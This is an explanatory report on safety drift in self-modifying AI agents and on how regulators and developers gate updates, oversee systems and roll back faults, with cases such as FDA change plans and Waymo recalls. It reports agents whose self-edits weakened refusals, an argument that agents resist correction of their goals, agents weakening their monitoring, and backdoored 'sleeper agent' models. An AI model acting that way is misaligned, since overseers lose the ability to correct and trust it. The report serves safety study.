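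*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying personal assistant with a copy that could not change. The assistants that changed completed more tasks (47.2% against 35.7%) but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed copies failed none. The fixed copies had no failures partly because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed copy would pass and the changed one would fail. Across all the candidate tests tried during that search, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed ones failed 833 (24%). Even this comparison may overstate the gap, since the search shaped many of the candidates. In one failure, an assistant had written a tool that removed private details from documents only when asked.

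A bad change does damage only if the agent later uses it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved one, and 15 caused harm in a new session.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the rewrite helps.

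The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts a set of coding problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The agents can't alter the archive or the rule for picking parents.

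After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the modifications or when there was no archive. The improvements also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

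Because the archive records every agent's parent and code, Zhang and colleagues could list each modification that led to the best agent. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have missed it. The researchers could also see what the agents had built, including more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

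No evidence of harmful behaviour was found in the agents. But the benchmarks measured coding ability, and the procedure of choosing among several attempts closely resembles the one that made AFlow's agent less safe. The improved agents would have to be tested to find out whether they still refused what the first one refused. The old versions may also be useful for repairs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that when versions share a failure, editing the initial version fixes it better than editing the one that failed.

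Later systems open more of the process to change. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agent edit the procedure that proposes improvements, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agents added a lasting memory and a way of tracking their own performance. What the agents learned from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped them grade mathematics. In the main experiments, people still fixed the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, so the agent that finishes a job may differ from the one that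 started it.

### Why a rational agent might keep its goals

There is an older theoretical argument that a capable agent would protect its goals from change. An agent that wants to win at chess has a reason not to become an agent that doesn't care about chess, since it would then win fewer games. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this holds. They consider an agent that can replace its own goals or its own way of choosing actions at any step, and that values a course of action as follows:

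V = E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and u₁ scores it by the agent's present goals. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over the futures the agent expects, given that its modified self will choose the actions.

Suppose a fault in the chess program lets the agent set its own score permanently to the maximum. An agent that judges the future by the goals it will have at that time makes the change, because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. An agent that ignores how changing itself affects its later actions is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident. An agent that uses the formula doesn't make the change, because a future self that no longer tries to win would do worse by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every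 later version of it will also act optimally by the original goals in the situations it reaches. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

This stability is a problem if the original goals were wrong, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. It may also switch off its own learning if learning would change its goals.

Language-model agents break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires an agent that knows what each change will do, and the authors call relaxing this requirement an important next step. SE-Agent had no way of knowing that notes on software repair would weaken its refusals. It also had no explicit goal by which to score possible futures. Its refusals were a tendency left by training, and the process that chose its notes gave no weight to keeping them. In AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a search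 program outside the agent uses test scores to decide which changes to keep.

The theorem also defines self-modification more narrowly. Under its definition, an agent that learns by a fixed rule follows a single policy throughout, however much its behaviour changes. Much of the drift in these experiments could therefore occur without the agent ever making the kind of choice the theorem covers. The experiments don't refute the argument, but it offers little reassurance about the agents people now use.

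### How far the evidence reaches

The best-supported finding is that saved experience can weaken refusals. Separate research groups found this in different agents and models, and the padding experiment rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The evidence on changes to model weights is narrower, and much of it comes from small models. For tools, SEABench's paired comparison is more informative than the misevolution study, which lacks a baseline, even though SEABench used selected tests.

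Nearly all these studies take place in simulated settings, and many use another language model to judge what counts as unsafe. Most also measure how agents respond to harmful requests, which an ordinary user may never make. The refund and privacy failures are closer to everyday use, but researchers designed those situations to provoke them.

Safety did not always decline. Six of the 21 combinations in *Practice Makes Unsafe* caused no harm in a new session, and on 242 of SEABench's candidate tests only the fixed assistant failed. Averages can also hide a few severe cases. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that losses were concentrated in a small number of agents' development paths, so a typical run could improve while a few went badly wrong. Safeguards in that study cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but caused agents to miss 16.5% of the improvements.

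There is much less evidence from real-world use than from experiments. Chen and colleagues discuss a recent real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they use it to show why tracing changes matters and do not attribute it to self-modification. The lack of clear cases is only weak evidence that drift is rare in practice. An operator whose agent gives slightly too many refunds would probably not notice unless the operator had kept the agent's earlier version and could run both versions on the same requests.

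## Approving changes before they are made

The operator of that refund agent could also compare the two versions before a change takes effect, and keep the old one if the new one does worse. Regulators must also decide when to check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. Later changes generally need a new submission. The maker of a device that uses machine learning must therefore either leave it unchanged while hospitals and patients change, or submit every retrained version to the FDA.

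A regulator can instead approve a plan for future changes. The maker specifies which parts of the product may change, how far, and which tests each new version must pass. The regulator reviews this plan together with the first version, and the maker may then release later versions without further approval if they follow the plan. Because the regulator approves these versions before they exist, the reliability of the approval depends on the plan's limits and tests.

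### The American plan for medical devices

FDA can authorise changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. It proposed the idea in 2019, and federal device law now provides for it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks device law, and FDA can respond with measures such as seizing the device.

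One of FDA's invented examples is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart, blood-pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer states this aim and specifies that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

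In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will make and test each change. It states where the new data will come from and how it will keep test data separate from training data. It lists the parts of the software that retraining may alter, the statistical tests and the pass marks. It also explains how users will learn of an update and how it will monitor the device afterwards. FDA recommends that the manufacturer compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version misses a pass mark because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that change.

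In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control. The manufacturer also considers how one change might affect another and what their combined effect would be.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the alarm software and run the tests. If false alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the margin, it updates the labelling, tells users, files a record and releases the new version without FDA review. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this improvement without a new submission, because the plan doesn't include a way to test predictions.

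FDA draws the boundary in similar places in its other examples. A maker of software that analyses skin lesions may add smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard, but not a heat-sensing camera that is not in the plan. It also may not offer patients a version meant for doctors. Manufacturers must also follow the method in the plan. In one example, the plan lists the change, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for what counts as a correct answer, so it must go back to FDA. Manufacturers generally need a new submission to change the plan itself, too.

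A plan could in principle cover a device that modifies itself. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and it mentions devices that adapt continuously to new data. It suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of such updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns against reading this as blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

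The sources describe only one real update in detail, and it is more conventional. Fibresolve is a locked system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, its makers retrained it under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the makers checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

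Few manufacturers have such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* gives a total of 1,430 authorised AI devices by the end of 2025, so only about 3% of all authorised AI devices have a plan. Dabek's group calls the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspects there are unidentified barriers. The count doesn't show how many manufacturers have released an update under their plan. Outsiders can't always see what a plan allows, because only 72% of the 43 reported all the elements the researchers looked for, including a list of the changes and a way of notifying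 users.

### The European Union's rules on modification

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in surgical robots. Before releasing such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

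Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. (Product liability law defines the term separately.) For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider fixed in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial under Article 43(4).

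Suppose a provider retrains its recruitment software every month on new applications. If the provider's original documents described the retraining and set limits on how performance could change, a version within those limits needs no new assessment. If the provider starts selling the software as a way to choose whom to promote, the software needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed.

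The exception resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. The paper treats FDA's plan as the most developed model available. FDA also reviews every plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of recruitment software carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wrote the limits also decides whether they are tight enough.

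Article 15(4) covers a problem that limits on performance can miss. Managers may mostly interview the applicants the recruitment software ranks highest, and the provider may then train the next version on which hires were successful. The training data won't show how the applicants ranked low would have done, so an early mistake about one group can reinforce itself. The Act's term for this is a feedback loop. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

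These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, regulators will have little occasion to decide how much detail a provider must specify in advance.

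### Software updates for cars

Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, a car maker must obtain a certificate for its software update management system, valid for at most three years. This system is the set of procedures the maker uses to track the software in each vehicle, check which vehicles an update suits, and determine whether the update affects anything that regulators have approved. If it does, the maker must take the update to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. Other updates can go out without this review. The maker must also inform the owner about updates, and a failed update must leave the car with its previous software or in a safe state.

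Under Regulation 156, the authority approves the maker's way of sorting updates, but the maker must still submit each significant update for approval. The regulation has no counterpart to FDA's list of future changes. Sorting is fairly easy when an update changes the radio, but harder when the maker retrains a driving network, because retraining to improve one manoeuvre may unintentionally alter others. The United States does not belong to the UN approval system, so the regulation doesn't govern Waymo's American taxis, and Waymo judges their updates against twelve criteria of its own.

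### Update gates for software agents

A software agent may propose more changes in a day than a device manufacturer makes in a year, too many to send each one to a regulator. Developers therefore build the approval step into the software as an update gate.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code. One copy, called Hope, has been talking to the public and modifying itself since February 2026. Users can suggest changes, but Hope decides which to pursue. Before a change takes effect, the software runs fixed checks, takes a digital fingerprint of the exact edit, collects verdicts from a review panel and then checks the fingerprint again. Any further edit cancels the review. When users pointed out that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a safeguard, which passed review. The agent can't raise its own spending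 limit or block the operator's stop command. The strength of the review is less certain because it depends on settings the owner chooses. Under one setting, no reviewer looks at how the edit fits the program as a whole.

A reviewer may approve an edit that reads well but doesn't work, so Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested each change by running it. After a failure, their agent writes a new rule for itself. A gate then tests the rule by replaying up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions in which part of the agent's work had gone well. To pass, the rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one of the failures, and must not lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed case. The agent can't edit the gate, the scoring or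 the stored cases.

Over 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. The gate rejected 383 of the others because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked. A gate that tested only whether a rule fixed the original failure would have accepted all 211.

Agents with this system completed more tasks in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every rule without testing it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the gate. The extra checks made the agents take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. When replay was impossible, the gate checked three later sessions for the original failure and did not test for side effects.

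### Proof before change

A gate that replays five sessions can't detect harm that occurs only in a sixth, but a proof could cover every case. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine changes itself only when it has such a proof. It starts with a program for its ordinary work, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the goal by which it scores outcomes. The second program searches for a proof that switching to a certain new program now will achieve more of the goal, on average, than keeping the present program running and continuing to search. The machine switches when it finds one, and it can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof search.

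The theorem compares switching now with waiting for something better, so the machine never makes a change that its axioms show to be premature. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a proven improvement can do harm. For a coding agent, somebody would have to state formally what users want and how a language model will respond to a new instruction, and nobody knows how to do either. The machine would also skip every good change it could not prove to be good.

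Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a more general limit. It covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting a customer's files. No single procedure can examine every possible program and always correctly determine whether it has that property.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will delete a file. If such a checker existed, we could take any calculation that deletes nothing and write a program that runs it, then deletes a file if the calculation finishes. Checking whether this program deletes a file would show whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for every calculation.

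The theorem rules out a universal test for changes to an agent's code, but a gate can still verify many particular changes and reject any it can't verify, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. Suppose an engineer changes the mine drone's rule from stopping when the distance reading falls below 1 metre to stopping when it falls below 1.2 metres. Every reading below 1 is also below 1.2, which proves that the new version stops in every case where the old one did. In proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula published in 1997, whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys a stated safety rule. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

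The theorem does not apply to some useful checks because they concern a program's text or permissions. For example, a gate can easily detect and reject an edit to the file that controls payments.

A locked neural network that labels a camera image does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking it, in principle, on every possible image. The main obstacles are that there are far too many images and that nobody can write down exactly which of them show a pedestrian.

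### How small errors add up

Without a proof, a gate has to rely on tests, and tests sometimes pass a bad change. Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful updates over time and each has a 5% chance of getting through. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If an approval gate stops 95% of harmful updates and its errors are independent, it is more likely than not to let at least one through by the 14th harmful proposal. After 100 harmful proposals, the chance is above 99%.

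The remedy is to set one error budget for the whole series. If the developer accepts a 5% risk in total and expects 20 updates, each test may have an error rate of only 0.25%. The chance that at least one harmful update passes cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, and this holds even if the tests are not independent. But an agent in continuous use has no fixed number of updates, so the shares have to shrink in such a way that even an endless series of them adds up to the budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the update in position k the share

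δₖ = δ₀ / (Z × k × ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

Here δ₀ is the total budget, and Z makes the shares add up to that total. Replacing 3.39 with 2, which Sengupta calls the obvious choice, would exceed the budget by 69%. The table shows the shares for a budget of 5%. The last column gives the test data each update needs relative to an ordinary 5% test, assuming a standard kind of test in which the amount grows with ln(1/δ).

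| Update | Permitted chance of error | Test data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 1.2 times |
| 5th | 0.09% | 2.3 times |
| 20th | 0.008% | 3.2 times |
| 100th | 0.0007% | 4.0 times |

The permitted error falls very fast, but the data needed grow slowly, so the budget is less expensive than it looks.

A gate can also exceed its error rate by checking the results too often. If it checks after every task and accepts the update as soon as the figures look good, a harmful update has many chances to pass by luck. "Anytime-valid" tests correct for this. One kind works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each result that the update is an improvement. The odds are set so that the stake does not grow on average if the update is not an improvement. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the gate can check after every result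 and accept the update once the stake reaches 20.

In Sengupta's design, the old and new versions attempt the same tasks. The gate calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement, then subtracts an allowance for how much the update shifts the pattern of results. It accepts the update if the final figure is no worse than a small tolerated loss, and otherwise keeps the old version. Each decision produces a certificate that records the outcome and how much of the budget the decision used.

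Sengupta says nobody has proved the whole arrangement safe. The individual statistical methods have published guarantees, but these may fail when the agent proposes the updates and might learn to exploit weaknesses in the test. The gate may also keep refusing changes forever. Sengupta left it out of the live coding trials because it was too slow, so their results are not evidence about the gate. In those trials, one model's score rose from 24 to 28 problems out of 52, and another's rose from 29 to 34.

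An error budget also covers only the harm the test measures. SE-Agent became better at repairing software and worse at refusing to write malicious code. A gate that scored only its repairs could have passed all those changes without making a statistical error.

### Changes that pass one at a time

Even when the gate measures the right thing, changes can combine to cause damage that none causes alone. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system that edits an agent's instructions, tools and memory. Its gate rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it had previously solved. On simulated telecom customer-service tasks, the system added a reminder to the agent's instructions in five consecutive rounds, and all five edits passed. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. In the next round, an AI reviewer noticed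 that all five edits were of the same type but approved a sixth anyway, and compliance fell to 80.7%.

The gate missed the decline because the agent had two attempts at each task, and one success was enough to count the task as solved. If its chance of success on a task drops from 95% to 60% per attempt, it will still solve the task 84% of the time. Each reminder could make the agent less reliable on many tasks without causing a recorded failure on any of them. The system found the pattern and replaced the reminders within two more rounds.

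On GAIA, a set of general research tasks, accuracy peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round, then fell and did not recover, ending at 49.5%. When the developers let the system keep separate versions of the agent for different groups of tasks, so that an edit for one group couldn't affect another, accuracy reached 87.4% and did not fall afterwards.

Tayebati and colleagues saw a milder case, although their system had a second check that retested all the accepted rules together. As one agent's collection grew from 13 rules to 70, it went from performing slightly better than an agent without rules to slightly worse. The second check replayed only stored failures and flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could not detect a slight decline spread over many tasks.

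An error budget limits how often a test gives the wrong answer, but it doesn't stop small permitted losses from adding up. If a gate compares each version only with the one before, as Sengupta's does, and tolerates a loss of one percentage point each time, an agent could lose 20 points in 20 updates even if every test worked as intended.

A gate could prevent that kind of slide by comparing each new version with the original as well as the current one, as FDA recommends for devices. In the telecom case, comparing overall compliance with the original agent's would have stopped the sixth reminder, which took the agent below its starting point of 89.5%. It would have missed the earlier drop from 100% to 94.7%, because catching that required comparing each version with the best one so far.

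## What people can still do once the system is in use

An update gate stops only the harmful changes that its tests can detect, so some faults will get into systems in use. The table lists six ways people can respond, using the example of an imaginary delivery robot that has started taking a short cut across a school playground.

| Intervention | With the delivery robot | What must be true for it to work |
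|---|---|---|
| Taking over | An operator steers it by remote control | The operator notices in time, understands the situation and has working controls |
| Stopping | The operator halts it | The command gets through, the robot can't override it, and standing still is safe |
| Restricting use | The company bars it from streets near schools | The company knows roughly when the fault occurs and can keep the robot out of those conditions |
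| Correcting by update | Engineers change the software so that it goes round | The engineers have found the cause, and their change breaks nothing else |
| Rolling back | The company restores last month's version | The company kept a complete copy, that copy lacks the fault, and it still works with today's maps and servers |
| Removing something learned | Developers undo the effect of the training routes that taught it the short cut | The developers can identify those routes and reach everything the robot derived from them |

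These measures have four common limits. People may notice the fault too late, not know which change caused it, or correct something other than the cause. Even a perfect correction can't undo an injury or retrieve information the system has already passed on.

### Taking over

A person can approve each of a machine's decisions, or watch it work and step in when necessary. Driving leaves no time to approve each decision, so the supervisor of a self-driving car has to watch and step in. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues argue in *Let Me Take Over* (2021) that having a person present is not enough for control. The supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing and what is happening around it, and both become harder to follow when the machine does nearly all the work. Skills also fade with disuse, so the supervisor may be out of practice when a rare emergency happens.

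Attention fades much faster than skill. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Supervising a car that almost never makes a mistake is a similar task.

Even an attentive driver needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in the shorter time and 190 metres in the longer one. The slowest response took more than 25 seconds. People react faster when the warning is urgent, but they can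 have their hands on the wheel without understanding the situation. In the Tempe crash, the software determined that the car needed emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact.

Methnani and colleagues propose variable autonomy, in which a person can take control of some or all of a machine's functions as conditions change. The designers have to decide beforehand who may take over which functions, and what that person needs to know. This approach suits a robot exploring a damaged building better than a car on a motorway, because the robot can wait while its operator studies the camera picture.

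### Stopping and restricting use

Stopping a machine takes less skill than steering it, but the machine needs a safe way to stop. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It then tried to pull over, a sensible response to many collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. Stopping a software agent can also be unsafe, for example when it is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another. Jobs it has scheduled and other agents it has started may keep running after it stops.

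An operator also has to know that something is wrong. Some software agents have weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them, which is a reason to keep both the monitoring and the stop command where the agent can't change them. The developers of Ouroboros, a self-editing agent, did this with its stop command.

Restricting use is often the quickest remedy when nobody has found the cause of a problem. Waymo has done this repeatedly in 2026. After its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, the company took them off freeways while it worked on a software fix, according to a recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returned them to freeways on 25 June.

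The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because its cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, and still had no permanent remedy at the end of November.

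The company can easily enforce a rule against driving on freeways because its maps show where they are, but flooded roads are harder to avoid. According to the recall summary *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Those measures might not keep a car away from a burst water main on a dry day.

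### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

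How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The strictest rule applies to software that identifies people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

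Under Article 14, a recruiter must be able to overrule software that ranks a good applicant last, but this helps only if the recruiter notices the mistake. With 300 applications to read in an afternoon, most people will look closely only at the top of the list. If retraining has moved every applicant from one district down a few places, no single ranking will look wrong, and somebody has to compare thousands of them to find the error. Article 14 therefore works best against errors that a person can see in a single case. For other errors, Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to think it breaks the Act's rules.

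Article 14 doesn't directly govern driverless cars, because the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to the EU's vehicle-approval law.

### Finding the change that caused a fault

To correct a fault or roll it back, engineers need to know when it began. Suppose the customer-service agent that gives too many refunds has made 1,000 recorded changes to itself. Its operator can restore the version halfway through the series and give it the same requests. If that version behaves well, the fault came later, and the operator next tests the version halfway through the later changes. Each test halves the number of changes that could have caused the fault, so about ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

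The search works only if the operator kept every version, the fault appears reliably, and a single change introduced it into all later versions. If two changes cause trouble only in combination, the search will identify the later one. Removing that change may stop the fault but leave the earlier change in place, where it could combine with some future change to cause trouble again.

The operator also has to roll back an agent's memory, tools and instructions together. If the operator restores the instruction file but leaves the agent's notes alone, the restored agent may read the notes and start giving refunds again. Rolling everything back also discards useful changes, perhaps including a security repair. Even a complete rollback changes only the agent and doesn't recover the money already refunded to customers.

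### Removing something a model has learned

Deleting a file won't remove a fault that lies in the model's weights. Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain material. The surest method is to retrain the model without that material, but for a large model this can take about as much computation as the original training. A developer who plans ahead can divide the data among several smaller models and combine their answers, then retrain only the one that used the unwanted data. For language models, developers more often add a short round of training that discourages the unwanted answers.

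Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning methods remove information or just make it harder to access. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and asked about the rest. Knowing the retrained facts would not help anyone guess the others, so correct answers had to come from information still in the weights. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

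Information that a model was trained to forget sometimes returns without anyone trying to recover it. Developers often store a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful for other tasks. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding erased much of the change.

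Both studies dealt with knowledge, but in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) looked at behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. The researchers had trained the models to do this deliberately, so behaviour that arises by accident might be easier to remove. All three results concern the methods of 2024, but they are still a good reason to retest a model after compression or further training, even if it passed a test straight after unlearning.

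Notes in an agent's memory are easier to delete, if the operator can find all the copies. The agent may have summarised a customer's medical details in a second file, built them into a tool or sent them to another agent. If it has emailed them to a stranger, changing the agent will not retrieve them.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals while children get on or off. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule more often after an update. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way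 of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. The company established only later that this was the first known case. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the Atlanta car drove across the front of a stopped bus, near children getting off, and then round its other side.

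Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Because the fault had appeared only with the August release, returning to the previous version might also have worked, though it would have undone the improvements in that release.

The Austin school district had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had a better fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five violations occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars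 may not have had the update yet, since the rollout had just begun. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had suspended service during those hours or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient.

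On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It attributed 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. If that attribution is right, the new software may have fixed the fault, and later violations had other causes.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update was meant to stop waiting cars from moving off to clear the way, and it couldn't correct a person's wrong answer.

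By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, School Transportation News reports. Five more violations in eight weeks is about 0.6 a week, or roughly one a week excluding the school holidays. Both rates are lower than 1.5 a week, but there are too few violations to show how much the update helped.

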